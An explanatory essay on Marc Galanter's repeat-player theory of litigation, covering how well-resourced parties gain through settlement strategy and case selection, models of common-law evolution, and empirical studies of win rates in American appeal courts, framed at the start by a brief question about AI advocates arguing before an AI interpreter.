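# Repeat players, inequality of arms and who wins adversarial contests

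## What is a repeat player, and why should one do better in court?

Many legal systems decide contested questions, including what a law means, by having opposing parties argue before a neutral judge. Scholars have asked for half a century whether the side with more money, practice and skill tends to win, and whether it also shapes the rules that later cases follow. AI raises a newer version of this question. If an AI system had final authority to interpret a constitution after other AI systems argued each side, the owners of the strongest advocates might be able to steer its interpretation.

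In adversarial procedure, the parties gather the evidence, choose the witnesses and make the arguments, and the judge decides between the two cases they present. Most disputes end before that in a settlement, in which the parties agree on an outcome, often a payment in return for dropping the claim. A party that loses at trial can usually appeal, asking a higher court to review the decision. In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, a higher court's ruling is also a precedent that courts follow in similar cases, so the outcome of a dispute between two parties can bind thousands of people who took no part in it. Precedent matters a great deal where judges interpret a founding text, meaning a constitution or charter that a legal order treats as its highest law. Such texts are often worded generally and hard to amend, and much of their working meaning comes from judges' rulings.

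### The 1974 article

In 1974 the American law professor Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, asked under what conditions litigation can make a society more equal. He used "litigation" to cover trials and also any claim pressed with the courts in mind, along with the threats and feints around it. He had spent much of the previous decade studying Indian law, where ambitious reforms had produced largely symbolic results, and Galanter (1999), in *Farther Along*, recalled that he wanted to show a subtler form of the same thing in the United States. A dozen or so law reviews rejected the paper before he published it in the *Law & Society Review*, which he had begun to edit. Twenty-five years later, Silbey (1999), in *From the Editor*, wrote that no other work on law and society had been cited more. Galanter died in April 2026, and Abel (2026), in the obituary *Marc Galanter*, all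 but equated him with the Law and Society Association, the scholarly body behind the journal.

Galanter divided a legal system into four elements: rules (the body of authoritative legal learning), courts (the institutions that apply it to particular cases), lawyers (people with specialised skill in both) and parties (persons or groups with claims). He began with the parties and asked how differences among them would affect the rest of the system, whereas most analysts began with the rules and asked how they affected the parties.

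Galanter made ordinary assumptions about the society around the courts. People with unequal wealth and power have opposing interests. Courts claim to apply general rules without regard to who the parties are, but the rules are complicated enough that anyone who can afford a lawyer hires one. Judges partly make the rules as they decide cases, and there is too little court time to give every claim a full hearing, so many parties settle. Higher bodies announce rules that lower courts, police and agencies have to carry out, and some of those rules never take effect in everyday practice. Galanter called the degree to which a rule takes effect its "penetration". He also assumed that judges apply the rules to everyone alike, and the advantage he described arises anyway.

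A repeat player, in his sense, is a party that has litigated often and expects to do so again, has little at stake in any one case, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. His examples are insurance companies, prosecutors and finance companies. A one-shotter goes to court rarely and cannot manage its claim as a matter of routine, because the claim is either too large for its means or too small to repay the cost of enforcing it. Accident victims and criminal defendants have too much riding on a single result, and a shopper to whom a grocer has given short weight has a claim too small to be worth pursuing.

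Galanter sorted cases by who sues whom and judged that the great bulk were brought by repeat players against one-shotters, such as creditors against debtors, landlords against tenants and prosecutors against defendants. He cited a survey of four small-town small claims courts in California, in which individuals made up 16 per cent of the plaintiffs and over 93 per cent of the defendants. Two companies that deal with each other year after year seldom sue each other, since each can punish the other by taking its business elsewhere. One-shotters seldom sue repeat players either. The large exception is American accident victims, who can sue without money because their lawyers can work for a contingent fee, which is a share of whatever the lawyer recovers and nothing if the claim fails.

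### Nine advantages

That exception makes a good running example. Suppose a driver knocks down a pedestrian, who then claims compensation. The driver's insurer conducts the defence because it will pay any award. The pedestrian has never made such a claim before, while the insurer handles thousands a year. Galanter listed nine advantages that a party like the insurer has, drawing for several of them on H. Laurence Ross's *Settled Out of Court* (1970), a study of how insurers and injury claimants bargain.

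The first advantage is foresight. The insurer has been through many claims, so it knows what will matter in the next one and can prepare for it. It writes the insurance policy, tells its drivers what to report after a crash, and opens a file within days. The pedestrian may not think about evidence until a lawyer asks for it months later. Companies use the same advantage when they draft standard contracts, as do landlords when they demand deposits.

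Repetition also makes expertise cheaper, because the insurer can spread the cost of learning about a type of injury over every claim that involves it. It can even do much of the work without lawyers, because it employs adjusters, who investigate claims and negotiate payments. Galanter found it ironic that the richer party can get competent help for less than a lawyer's price, while the individual cannot.

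Repeat players also get to know the people who run the courts. The insurer's lawyers appear before the same judges and clerks month after month. Galanter cited a 1969 study by Jacob of a court that handled orders to deduct debts from wages. The clerk scheduled cases so that one or two of the large creditors came in each day, which evened out his workload. Jacob saw no other favouritism, but he thought the clerk was more likely to believe the creditor than the debtor, simply because he knew the creditor.

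A fourth advantage is in bargaining. If the insurer calls an offer final and then raises it, other claimants' lawyers may hear of it and hold out for more in many later cases. The insurer's threat to go to trial is credible because everyone can see that it has this reason to stand firm. The pedestrian has no future claims to protect and no reputation for standing firm.

The fifth advantage is the ability to play the odds. Suppose the pedestrian has an even chance of winning $100,000 at trial and an even chance of getting nothing. The claim is worth $50,000 on average, but the pedestrian has medical bills and only one case, and may well prefer a certain $30,000. The insurer has a thousand such claims. Leaving legal costs aside, it will pay close to $50,000 a claim if it tries them all, whatever happens in this one, so any settlement under $50,000 is a gain. Up to $20,000 of the claim's value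 can pass to the insurer merely because it can bear the risk and the pedestrian cannot. Studies of car-accident claims in the early 1960s had found that small claims were overpaid and large ones underpaid, and Galanter thought that this fitted. Fighting a small claim costs more than the claim is worth, and people with grave injuries accept a discount to escape delay and uncertainty. The figures do not show how much of that discount comes from fear of the gamble and how much from the wait.

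Advantages six and seven concern the rules themselves. An insurer can lobby legislators about accident compensation over many years, and it knows more about claims than most of them do. Because there are not many insurers, they can also act together fairly easily. An insurer can also play for rules in court. Galanter split the outcome of a case into a tangible gain, which is what a party wins in the case itself, and a rule gain, which is what it wins because the ruling will govern later cases. The pedestrian wants the money and has no reason to care how the ruling will affect the next person hit by a car. The insurer can settle the cases that look likely to produce an unfavourable ruling and fight the others, so that over time the precedents come to favour it. Galanter cautioned, though, that parties argue about what the rule is in only a small fraction of lawsuits, and he did not think rule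 gain was the main factor in which cases a company settles.

The last two advantages concern penetration, the extent to which a rule changes what happens in practice. The insurer knows from experience which new rules will change what it pays and which will remain symbolic, so it can concede the symbolic ones and save its effort for those that cost money. When a rule favours the insurer, it can spend what is needed to put the rule into practice by training its adjusters to rely on it in every negotiation, whereas a pedestrian may never learn of a rule that protects them.

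Galanter illustrated how little a legal victory may bring with a survey of 195 individuals who had succeeded as plaintiffs in two Manhattan small claims courts. Only half of those with a court judgment had managed to collect the money, by themselves or through enforcement officers. However, Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, pointed to research in which individuals who beat organisations in small claims courts were likely to collect in full, while organisations that beat individuals often collected a fraction or nothing. Collection therefore depends partly on whether the loser can pay, and in that respect a pedestrian with a judgment against an insurer is well placed.

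### Lawyers and courts

The pedestrian can hire a lawyer, who is also a repeat player. A specialist in injury claims may even know the insurer's adjusters by name. Ross found that claimants with lawyers recovered money more often than those without, and recovered more in comparable cases. He found that claimants who hired negligence specialists did best. Galanter accepted that specialised lawyers for victims should close the gap in expertise, bring some economies of scale and make threats of trial believable.

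He doubted that it could do the rest. An insurer's lawyer can give up one case to improve the company's position in fifty others, because all of them belong to the same client, but the pedestrian's lawyer would be acting unethically by sacrificing one client for the next. Rosenthal concluded in a 1970 study that, on all but the largest injury claims, a lawyer lost money by preparing thoroughly instead of settling early. The pedestrian's lawyer also has reason to keep the adjuster, the court and whoever referred the client content, because the lawyer will deal with them again, while the pedestrian will probably never return. A lawyer hired after the accident cannot change the arrangements that the insurer made before it. At the time, professional rules against advertising and soliciting also made it hard for victims to find the right lawyer.

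Lempert overstated when he called the treatment of lawyers a major omission in Galanter's article, which gives the subject several pages, but the two did disagree about how much a good lawyer helps a one-shotter. Lempert thought that a one-shotter with an experienced specialist may have many of a repeat player's advantages, and that any advantage an insurer still has then comes more from wealth and power than from repetition. Galanter thought that a specialist narrows the gap but leaves the repeat player with its most valuable advantages, such as playing the odds and playing for rules. Only evidence from cases with equally good lawyers on both sides could settle the disagreement.

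Courts add to the insurer's lead in two ways. The first is what Galanter called their passivity. Judges in an adversarial system wait for somebody to bring a claim, then act as umpires, leaving each side to find its own evidence and treating both as though they had equal money, skill and means of investigation. The more a procedure leaves to the parties, the more it helps the one with the larger staff. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, 1999) quotes Judge Richard Posner making this point in *Russell v. Acme-Evans* (1995), an opinion that cited Galanter's 1974 article. A worker alleged that his employer had dismissed him because of his race and age, and Posner ruled on whether the worker had enough evidence to reach trial. Posner wrote that an hourly worker's likely award rarely justifies a large investment in evidence at that stage, while employers have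 every incentive to spend heavily and so deter other suits. He saw no way to lighten the worker's burden without taking from employers procedural rights that also help judges tell real claims from spurious ones.

Courts are not always equally passive toward both sides. Observers in Detroit's landlord and tenant court, whose report Galanter cited, saw judges ask tenants for receipts and corroboration but leave landlords' claims unquestioned, while clerks helped landlords fill in forms. The court held a late landlord's case open for about 45 minutes but gave late tenants no grace period. After the observers asked about this, the court allowed tenants half an hour, so the earlier difference looks more like habit than hostility.

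The other way is overload, because there are far more claims than courts can hear in full. According to Galanter, delay reduces the value of an award, keeping a case alive costs money, and officials who want a clear docket either push the parties to settle or adopt rules that discourage suing. All this favours whoever holds the money in the meantime, which in an injury claim is the insurer. William Howard Taft, soon to be President of the United States, told Virginia's lawyers in 1908 that delay was a great advantage to the litigant with "the longer purse", in a passage that Galanter quoted in 1999.

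Overloaded courts also have to choose which cases to delay. One court described in the 1974 article's notes delayed only injury cases with juries. It heard commercial cases on time, as well as injury claims decided by a judge alone, but judges awarded about 20 per cent less than juries did in comparable cases. Accident victims there could wait for a jury or have a judge decide sooner, probably for less money.

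### Limits that Galanter set himself

Galanter described the whole argument as "speculative and tentative". He assembled it from other people's studies and common knowledge, and did not test it himself. Grossman and colleagues complained that readers often mistake it for a theory of class power in which the rich always win. It describes a position of advantage, and predicts that those who are already strong will tend to occupy it.

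One-shotters and repeat players are the ends of a continuum. Professional criminals fall in the middle, as do taxpayers and people on welfare, who face the same agency year after year but have the resources for at most one legal fight with it. Destitute alcoholics whom the police arrest again and again are, as Galanter noted, a very common sort of repeat player, but they gain few of the nine advantages because they have too little to bargain with now and no means of planning for later.

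One-shotters also have an advantage. Someone who will never meet the opponent again can fight all out "without fear of reprisal", which a company with a reputation for reasonableness cannot do. A pedestrian who seems not to care what the fight costs may frighten an insurer into a better offer. According to Galanter, this works only if the one-shotter has the means to do real damage and convinces the other side that the threat is serious.

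Repeat players also make mistakes of a particular kind, because most are organisations that act through employees with careers to protect. Ross found insurers taking large claims to trial when settling would have served the company better, because no employee wanted to answer for agreeing to the sum. In 1999 Galanter conceded that corporations blunder as individuals do, but he still thought that, on the whole, their greater capability outweighed the blunders. He said he would now pay more attention to the organisational character of the parties.

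### Wealth or repetition?

The insurer in the example is both rich and experienced, so the example cannot show which of the two gives it the advantage. Galanter distinguished repeat players from the "haves", but observed that most repeat players in the United States are larger, richer and more powerful than most one-shotters. A party can have wealth, experience, both or neither, so there are four kinds of party.

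| | Often in court | Rarely in court |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich** | An insurer; a finance company; a car manufacturer that faces a series of suits from its dealers | A wealthy person on trial for a crime; a millionaire in a divorce |
| **Poor** | A destitute alcoholic with dozens of arrests; a debtor whom one creditor after another sues | A pedestrian without savings whom a car has injured; a tenant facing a first eviction |

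Lempert argued that repetition does not help on its own, because the repeat litigants at the bottom left do no better than the one-time litigants at the bottom right. Criminal courts give heavier sentences to people with a record, and a defendant with earlier convictions must either testify and let the prosecutor use those convictions to attack his honesty, or stay silent and let the jury wonder why. Lempert also knew of no evidence that being sued by one creditor teaches a debtor to beat the next.

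This does not refute the 1974 article, which excludes the destitute by definition: a repeat player must have the resources to pursue its long-run interests. But the definition therefore has wealth built into it, and a study that finds such parties winning cannot credit repetition with the result. (Poor people can acquire resources by joining together, in a tenants' union for example. Galanter went on to propose reforms of that sort, and *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* (1999) attributes part of the article's influence to the tension between that hope and the gloomier prediction.)

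It would help to compare rich parties that litigate often with rich parties that rarely do. Lempert found only one study in the 1999 anniversary collection that came close to this, on Russian companies. It showed no consistent effect of repetition, but it measured how the companies managed their disputes, not who won in court. Lempert guessed that repetition matters mainly in combination with wealth and power. He thought its effect might peak in contests between two parties of middling strength, where the more experienced one might benefit both from its experience and from litigating for favourable precedents. In his account, weak parties cannot afford to litigate for precedent, however often they appear in court, and a very strong one-shotter can hire lawyers whose experience substitutes for its own.

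## How can a litigant shape the rules as well as win cases?

A party that prepares better or bargains harder gains at its opponent's expense, but one that tries to shape the rules can also gain at the expense of people it has never met. This is possible because courts develop the law as they settle disputes. Galanter noted that judges need not admit to making rules, as long as the result of one case influences the next in a way the repeat player can predict.

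### Choosing which cases become law

Suppose no court has yet decided whether a careless driver must compensate a parent for the shock of a child's injury, and an insurer receives two such claims. One comes from a mother who was holding her child's hand when the car hit, and who has been unable to work since. The other comes from a father who heard about his child's accident by telephone and missed a week of work. The claims raise the same legal question, but a judge who hears the mother's claim is more likely to answer it in favour of parents.

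The insurer settles with the mother. A settlement creates no precedent, so the question stays open. The insurer refuses to pay the father, and if he persists it takes his case to judgment. If the trial judge finds for him, the insurer can pay him, since a trial court's ruling usually binds no other court, or appeal if it expects the higher court to disagree. A win on appeal gives it a precedent that its adjusters can cite to every parent who claims afterwards. Later parents in the mother's position will have to persuade a court that the ruling does not cover them.

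The insurer may pay the mother more than she would have won at trial, and spend more on lawyers against the father than he asked for. In Galanter's terms, it gives up tangible gain for rule gain. The mother makes the opposite trade, taking the money and giving up a ruling that would have helped other parents.

Galanter took his fullest real example from a 1966 study by Stewart Macaulay of American car manufacturers and their dealers. A federal statute, the Good Faith Act, let dealers sue manufacturers who had cancelled their franchises in bad faith. Few of these suits threatened a manufacturer with serious losses, but the manufacturers wanted court rulings that would tell their field staff how far they could go. Macaulay gave the example of a manufacturer spending $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000. A dealer's lawyer working for a contingent fee could not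 match that spending. The manufacturers' lawyers reused and improved the same brief from case to case, and could advise the company on what records to keep in case a dealer sued. Manufacturers could fight and appeal where the facts were bad for the dealer and settle where they were good. The dealers mostly wanted money, so the manufacturers could control which cases the courts saw. Macaulay concluded that this produced a series of cases favourable to the manufacturers. Nobody can know how the courts would have ruled in the cases that settled, so his study cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of the Act's wording.

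Rothstein, whom Galanter quoted, observed in 1974 that a party with many cases in several courts can stress different issues in different courts, stall some cases while pushing others, and create conflicts between lower courts so that a higher court will take up the question. Such a party can also keep a question away from judges. Grossman and colleagues described companies that bury an arbitration clause in their standard contracts, so that a private arbitrator chosen by the company decides any dispute. An arbitrator's decision does not bind later courts, so a customer who wins in arbitration sets no precedent for other customers.

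The federal government appeals selectively. The Solicitor General, who represents it in the Supreme Court, decides which of its defeats to take there. According to a 1971 study by Scigliano that Galanter cited, the Solicitor General authorised an appeal in a tenth of the defeats the government could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. Scigliano explained that a lower-court defeat usually matters much less to the government than to other parties, and that the government, unlike private litigants, has an independent check on its wish to litigate further.

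This selectivity did not give the government a much higher success rate. It won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought, but appellants of all kinds won about two-thirds of theirs. The government stood out when its opponents appealed, winning 56 per cent of those cases in 1964–66, whereas a party defending an appeal would ordinarily win about a third. Since the opponents had chosen to bring those appeals, the government's own choice of appeals cannot directly explain the result. Scigliano pointed to the skill of the Solicitor General's office, its standing with the Justices and the government's agreement with the Court on doctrine. The figures show that a repeat player can let nine defeats in ten stand. They do not show how far it improved the rules by doing so, because a success rate counts every ruling equally, however much it changed the law.

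Galanter thought that litigants' strategy shapes the law alongside legal tradition, ideas from outside the law and judges' own preferences, and that rules could still develop in favour of one-shotters. But judges have to wait for a case, and repeat players have more control over which cases arrive.

That control weakens when claimants want a ruling more than money. Galanter cited a survey by Mayhew in which Detroit residents said how they had wanted their most serious problem settled. Among those whose problem was discrimination, 31 per cent wanted justice or a vindication of their rights, compared with 4 per cent of those with a problem over an expensive purchase and none of those with a landlord-tenant problem. Courts do not always welcome such claimants. A lawyer named Katz reported that a judge appointed a psychiatrist to examine his client after Katz said the client had forbidden him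 to negotiate a settlement.

### A worked example

A calculation shows how far choosing which cases go to trial can, by itself, skew the precedents. Suppose that a firm faces a long series of claims, each worth 100 if the claimant wins and nothing otherwise. The claimant's probability of winning at trial is *q*, which both sides know. *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the claims, so claimants would win half the cases if all of them went to trial. Trials cost nothing. A ruling for the firm is worth 4,000 to it in later cases, and a ruling against it costs it 4,000. Each claimant will never be in court again and does not care about the rule, so they accept a settlement of 100*q*, the average result of a trial.

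If the firm settles, it pays 100*q*. If it fights, it also pays 100*q* on average, and it gets a ruling. With probability 1 − *q* the ruling is worth 4,000, and with probability *q* it costs 4,000, so on average it is worth

4,000(1 − *q*) − 4,000*q* = 4,000(1 − 2*q*).

This is positive only when *q* is below 0.5, so the firm fights those cases and settles the rest. Among the cases it fights, *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so it averages 0.25. The firm therefore wins 75 per cent of the cases that produce a precedent, even though the merits are even across all the claims.

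| Claimant's chance of winning | Settlement | Average value of a ruling to the firm | Firm's choice if the claimant has no stake in the rule | Average value of a ruling to a claimant with the opposite stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | +3,200 | Fight | −3,200 |
| 30% | 30 | +1,600 | Fight | −1,600 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | Either | 0 |
| 70% | 70 | −1,600 | Settle | +1,600 |
| 90% | 90 | −3,200 | Settle | +3,200 |

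Choosing which claims go to trial gains the firm an average of 1,000 per claim, counting those that settle. If all the claims went to trial, the favourable and unfavourable rulings would cancel out and the firm would gain nothing from the rule. The firm gains even though the judge decides each case correctly and no claimant receives less on average than the claim is worth. The loss falls on later claimants, who face a rule built mostly from weak cases.

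Some claimants might do better still. A claimant with a 90 per cent chance of winning expects 90 from a trial, but the firm would pay up to 3,290 to avoid the ruling, so a claimant who realises this can ask for far more than 90. The firm then pays more to settle, but the same cases settle and the precedents stay as one-sided as before.

When trials are free, any stake in the rule, however small, gives the firm the same 75 per cent share of precedents as a stake of 4,000. Trial costs raise or lower that share, depending on who bears them. If each trial costs the firm 800, it fights only when *q* is below 0.4, and 80 per cent of the precedents favour it. If instead each trial costs the claimant 20, claimants with less than a 20 per cent chance of winning drop their claims. The firm then loses its easiest wins, and its share falls to about 65 per cent.

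Suppose instead that the claimant's stake in the rule is equal and opposite to the firm's, because a trade union brings the claims and will bring many more. A ruling for the claimant is worth 4,000 to the union, and a ruling for the firm costs the union 4,000. If the claimant has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the union expects to gain 70 in money and 1,600 from the rule at trial, so it will not settle for less than 1,670. The firm expects to lose the same amount and will not pay more. If the claimant has a 30 per cent chance, the firm would like a ruling, but the union expects a ruling to cost it 1,600 and would rather abandon a claim worth 30.

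More generally, write *F* for the firm's stake in the rule and *C* for the claimant's. The money passes from one side to the other and cancels out, so the two sides' combined gain from a trial is

(*F* − *C*)(1 − 2*q*).

When *C* is zero, as in the first version, the parties gain jointly from trying the cases that the firm will probably win and settling the others. When *C* equals *F*, the expression is zero for every value of *q*, so selecting cases brings no joint gain. When *C* is larger than *F*, the precedents favour claimants instead. Selection favours the party with more to gain from the rule, which is often, though not always, the richer party.

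Someone who counted only the judgments in the first version would find that the firm won three in four, and might credit its lawyers or suspect the judge of bias. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives a general model of such distortions, which matters for any attempt to measure who wins.

### Does litigation select good rules?

Economists have asked whether rules that emerge in this way are efficient, meaning that they keep the total cost to everyone as low as possible, whoever bears it. Richard Posner, later the judge in the Russell case, argued in the 1970s that common-law rules tend to be efficient. But his explanation relied on judges having a taste for efficiency, and few economists found it convincing. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest proposed explanations that relied on litigants instead. Rubin's survey of the debate, *Judge Made Law* (1998),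 sets out both models and the objections to them.

To illustrate Rubin's model, suppose that sparks from a railway's engines burn crops worth 100 a year on a farming company's land, and that guards costing 40 a year would stop the sparks. The railway is not legally required to pay for the crops. This rule is inefficient because it costs the company 100 a year and saves the railway only 40. Rubin assumed that the parties cannot bargain this inefficiency away when they settle a claim, so the company has more to gain from a new ruling than the railway has to lose, and the dispute goes to court. If the company loses, the rule stays the same, and the company can sue again after the next fire. Once a judge changes the rule, the railway would gain 40 a year by reversing it and the company would lose 100, so together they have nothing to gain by going back to court. In Rubin's model, parties therefore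 keep litigating inefficient rules until a judge replaces them, and settle their disputes under efficient ones.

Priest reached a similar conclusion by arguing that inefficient rules raise the stakes in the disputes they govern, and that people are less likely to settle when more is at stake. Inefficient rules are therefore litigated more often than efficient ones, even if litigants consider only their current claim. Some thirty years later, in *Legal Change*, Miceli (2009) confirmed that this selection of disputes can move the law towards efficiency without any help from judges, provided that the judges are unbiased. If they are biased, the result depends on whether the bias outweighs the selection.

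William Landes and Posner himself concluded in *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979) that the argument overstated the tendency towards efficiency. Rubin had treated a precedent as either standing or overturned, but a lawsuit that fails to overturn a precedent can strengthen it. The farming company therefore risks strengthening the precedent each time it sues. By the formula above, which counts losses as well as gains, a trial is worthwhile only where the company's chance of winning is better than even, and against an established precedent it seldom is. In 1983 Parsons combined this point with Priest's point that bad rules produce the most litigation. If litigation can also entrench a rule, the common law might drift towards rules that cause too many accidents.

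The evidence does not favour a general drift towards efficiency. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer) examined 465 American state appeal decisions between 1970 and 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction disputes, which limits lawsuits over purely financial harm. The law did not settle, and it developed differently in different states. One rule in one industry is a narrow test, but the theory ought to work well in a commercial field like this. Judges' preferences may be part of the reason. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) modelled appeal judges as more likely to overrule a precedent the further it lies from their own bias, and found the conditions for convergence on efficient rules "implausibly strict".

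On the question of who shapes the rules, the most important objection came from Jack Hirshleifer in 1982 and concerns the parties' stakes. In Rubin's model, the law moves towards efficiency only if the party that wants the efficient rule has a continuing interest in the law. *Litigation, Judicial Path-Dependence, and Legal Change* lists the situations Rubin considered: both parties want a precedent because they expect similar cases, only one does, or neither does. If the burned fields belong to a hundred smallholders who each lose 1 a year, instead of to one company, the total loss is still 100, but a ruling is worth only 1 a year to each smallholder and 40 to the railway. The railway now has the larger stake in any single case, and selection favours the inefficient rule. Hirshleifer concluded more generally that the law can come to favour whichever side can more easily organise and pay for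 litigation, whether or not the result is efficient.

Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, accepted that interest groups can use the courts much as they use legislatures. He argued that the common law looked efficient mainly because most of it dated from a time when organising such groups was expensive. The groups that benefit need not be companies. Rubin and Bailey (1994) found that plaintiffs' lawyers had shaped modern American injury law. Unlike their injured clients, these lawyers have a stake in future cases because they make their living from such claims.

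Gillian Hadfield argued in a 1992 article on bias in the evolution of legal rules that judges see only a biased sample of possible cases, because the existing rules influence who ends up in court. A farmer who has stopped planting beside the railway line because of the sparks has no burned crop to sue over. The judge never learns what the rule has cost that farmer, and so cannot find the efficient rule even by trying to. Hadfield's objection does not depend on who has the larger stake in precedent. *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (Hylton, 2005) added a model in which trends can favour the better-informed litigant and bias the legal standard even if judges do not try to bring this about.

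These positions differ on whether the harm a rule does appears in the stakes of the people who come to court. Rubin's argument requires the injured side to expect further cases, and Priest's requires the harm to raise the stakes of each dispute. If either condition holds, litigation puts pressure on bad rules. In Hirshleifer's case, the harm is real but divided among people who each have too little reason to fight for a new rule. In Hadfield's, some of those harmed have no case to bring. Galanter's one-shotters resemble the smallholders, so his prediction differs from Rubin's early one, although both depend on litigants choosing which cases to fight.

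### Losing by winning

A new statute is a good place to look for the effect because nearly every question about its meaning is open at first. The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 gave many American workers a right to unpaid leave for a serious illness, a new child or a sick relative. Catherine Albiston's *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999) starts from Galanter's account of playing for rules and analyses the judicial opinions that interpreted the Act in its early years.

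American civil procedure gives an employer several chances to choose between settling and fighting. Before trial, the employer can ask the judge for summary judgment, a ruling that the worker's evidence could not support a verdict. If the judge agrees, the case ends, often with a written opinion on why the Act did not protect this worker. If the judge refuses, the employer can still settle before trial. Even a worker who wins at trial may do little to shape the law, because a jury's verdict does not explain it.

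Albiston called the result the "paradox of losing by winning". Workers could use the Family and Medical Leave Act to obtain benefits, but when they succeeded, their disputes were often not among the cases in which judges decided what the Act meant. Their victories left few favourable precedents, while early opinions in cases that other workers lost could influence how later judges read the Act. Albiston's later book, *Institutional Inequality and the Mobilization of the Family and Medical Leave Act*, also linked the disappearance of the cases most likely to produce expansive readings to a weaker symbolic effect of the law.

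Her evidence fits the settlement example closely, but the opinions alone cannot prove that employers' choices caused the pattern. Judges may have read the Act narrowly for other reasons, and workers with weak claims may have been more willing to sue. Settlements are mostly private, so researchers can seldom compare the strength of settled cases with that of cases the courts decided.

Charles Epp, commenting on her article in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, distinguished winning disputes from influencing legal policy. He wrote that precedents on statutes of this kind are likely to favour the policies that repeat-player organisations prefer, even when their one-shot opponents win particular disputes. An employer may therefore lose many disputes and pay many workers, yet still keep the law from moving far in the workers' favour.

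Employers can also remove disputes from the courts at an earlier stage. Epp discussed work by Edelman and Suchman on large organisations that had built internal complaint systems, especially for discrimination, the area in which workers had become most able to threaten them with lawsuits. The mediators in these systems come almost entirely from management. An organisation has reasons to treat complainants with some fairness, because they would otherwise stop trusting the process. But a complaint that ends there produces no public ruling. Galanter predicted in 1974 that reforms which strengthened one-shotters would encourage private systems in lasting relationships such as employment.

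Epp also found support in later research for Galanter's hope that one-shotters would do better by organising. Susan Lawrence's study of the federal Legal Services Program, which paid for lawyers for the poor, found that representation by an organisation was necessary to get poverty issues onto the courts' agenda. Beth Harris found that legal services lawyers had helped develop a right to housing for homeless families in some states, although their chances of success were poor. In the terms of the worked example, such organisations raise *C*, the claimants' stake in the rule, and so reduce the gain the other side can make by selecting cases.

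Reform groups also select cases. According to *The Upside of Losing*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, the usual advice among them is to focus on the disputes they are most likely to win and to avoid litigation that might strengthen a bad precedent. The essay argues against always following this advice, because a well-publicised defeat can show the public what the current law does to people, and the backlash may help reformers outside the courts.

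A reform group also has less control over settlement than an insurer. An insurer can choose between saving money and pursuing a rule it wants, but a reform group usually acts for a client, who decides whether to settle. When an employer offers a worker with a strong case more than a trial is likely to bring, the worker may take the money even if the group wants a precedent. The group therefore needs clients who will turn down a good offer. Going by Mayhew's figures, such clients would be easiest to find in discrimination disputes, but even there fewer than a third of the people he surveyed had wanted vindication.

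## Do better-resourced parties win more often?

According to party capability theory, parties with more resources and experience win more often. Political scientists have tested this mainly by counting wins and losses in published appeal decisions, which cover many decades and are easy to obtain. But these decisions seldom record how rich either side was or how often it had been to court.

Researchers sort the parties into types and assume that some types are usually stronger than others. Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, used five: individuals, business proprietors, business organisations, small-town governments, and city and state governments. They assumed that organisations are stronger than individuals, large organisations stronger than small ones, and governments stronger than businesses of similar size because governments are more likely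 to be repeat players. When several parties appealed together, the researchers classed the side by its strongest member.

These assumptions are sometimes wrong. A tenant may be richer than the landlord. When an injured pedestrian sues a driver, the judgment may name the two individuals but omit the insurer who pays for the defence, so the case looks like a contest between equals. Such errors misclassify some strong and weak parties, so the true gap between them is probably wider than the measured one.

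In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, a 1999 article on the federal appeal courts one level below the US Supreme Court, Songer, Sheehan and Haire checked their ranking of parties on two small samples of 1988 cases. None of the individuals in 30 cases had appeared in those courts in the previous five years, but 24 of 50 businesses had. The "business" category therefore mixes repeat players and one-shotters.

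### Net advantage

Appeal courts uphold most of the decisions that reach them. The state supreme courts that Wheeler and colleagues studied upheld about 60 per cent, and the federal courts in the 1999 article upheld 72 per cent. Appeal judges generally defer to the trial judge or jury on the facts and overlook errors that did not affect the outcome. Losers often appeal despite poor odds, because much is at stake or because an appeal delays payment. A party that mostly defends judgments it won will therefore win most of its appeals even if it has no advantage.

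Wheeler and colleagues calculated each type of party's net advantage, which is its success rate when it appeals minus its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it.

| | City | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals it brings | 20 | 80 |
| Appeals it wins | 6 (30%) | 32 (40%) |
| Appeals brought against it | 80 | 20 |
| Appeals its opponents win | 24 (30%) | 5 (25%) |
| Share of all its cases that it wins | 62% | 47% |
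| Net advantage | 0 | +15 points |

The city wins more of its cases only because it is usually defending a judgment. In the same role, its opponents do exactly as well as it does. The company loses more often than it wins, yet it does better than its opponents both when defending a judgment and when challenging one.

Real figures can mislead in the same way. In the state supreme courts, business organisations lost 50.7 per cent of their cases against individuals, but they had brought more of the appeals. They won 39.1 per cent of their appeals, while individuals won 37.3 per cent of theirs, which gave the organisations a net advantage of 1.8 points.

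Net advantage corrects for how often a party has to appeal, but not for how carefully it chooses its appeals. A government that appeals only its strongest cases will have a high net advantage even if its lawyers are ordinary. The measure is also uninformative when both parties are of the same type, such as two individuals, because one must win and the other must lose. About 40 per cent of the state cases were of this kind, so the more informative figures come from contests between parties of different types.

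### American state and federal courts

Wheeler and colleagues sampled 5,904 opinions from the supreme courts of 16 states, taking 18 cases from each court in every fifth year from 1870 to 1970. After they dropped cases with no clear winner or no clear type of party, more than 5,300 remained. In contests between unequal types of party, the stronger party won 42.0 per cent of the appeals it brought and the weaker party won 36.8 per cent, a net advantage of 5.2 percentage points.

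The gap was wider when the relationship between the two sides made it clearer which was stronger. Landlords had a net advantage of 19.2 points over tenants, though on fewer than 100 appeals. Employers led employees by 12.2 points, creditors led debtors by 9.4 and employers led injured workers by 7.6. The pattern reversed in company law, where individuals led businesses by 27.4 points on 63 appeals, but individuals in these disputes are not necessarily poor.

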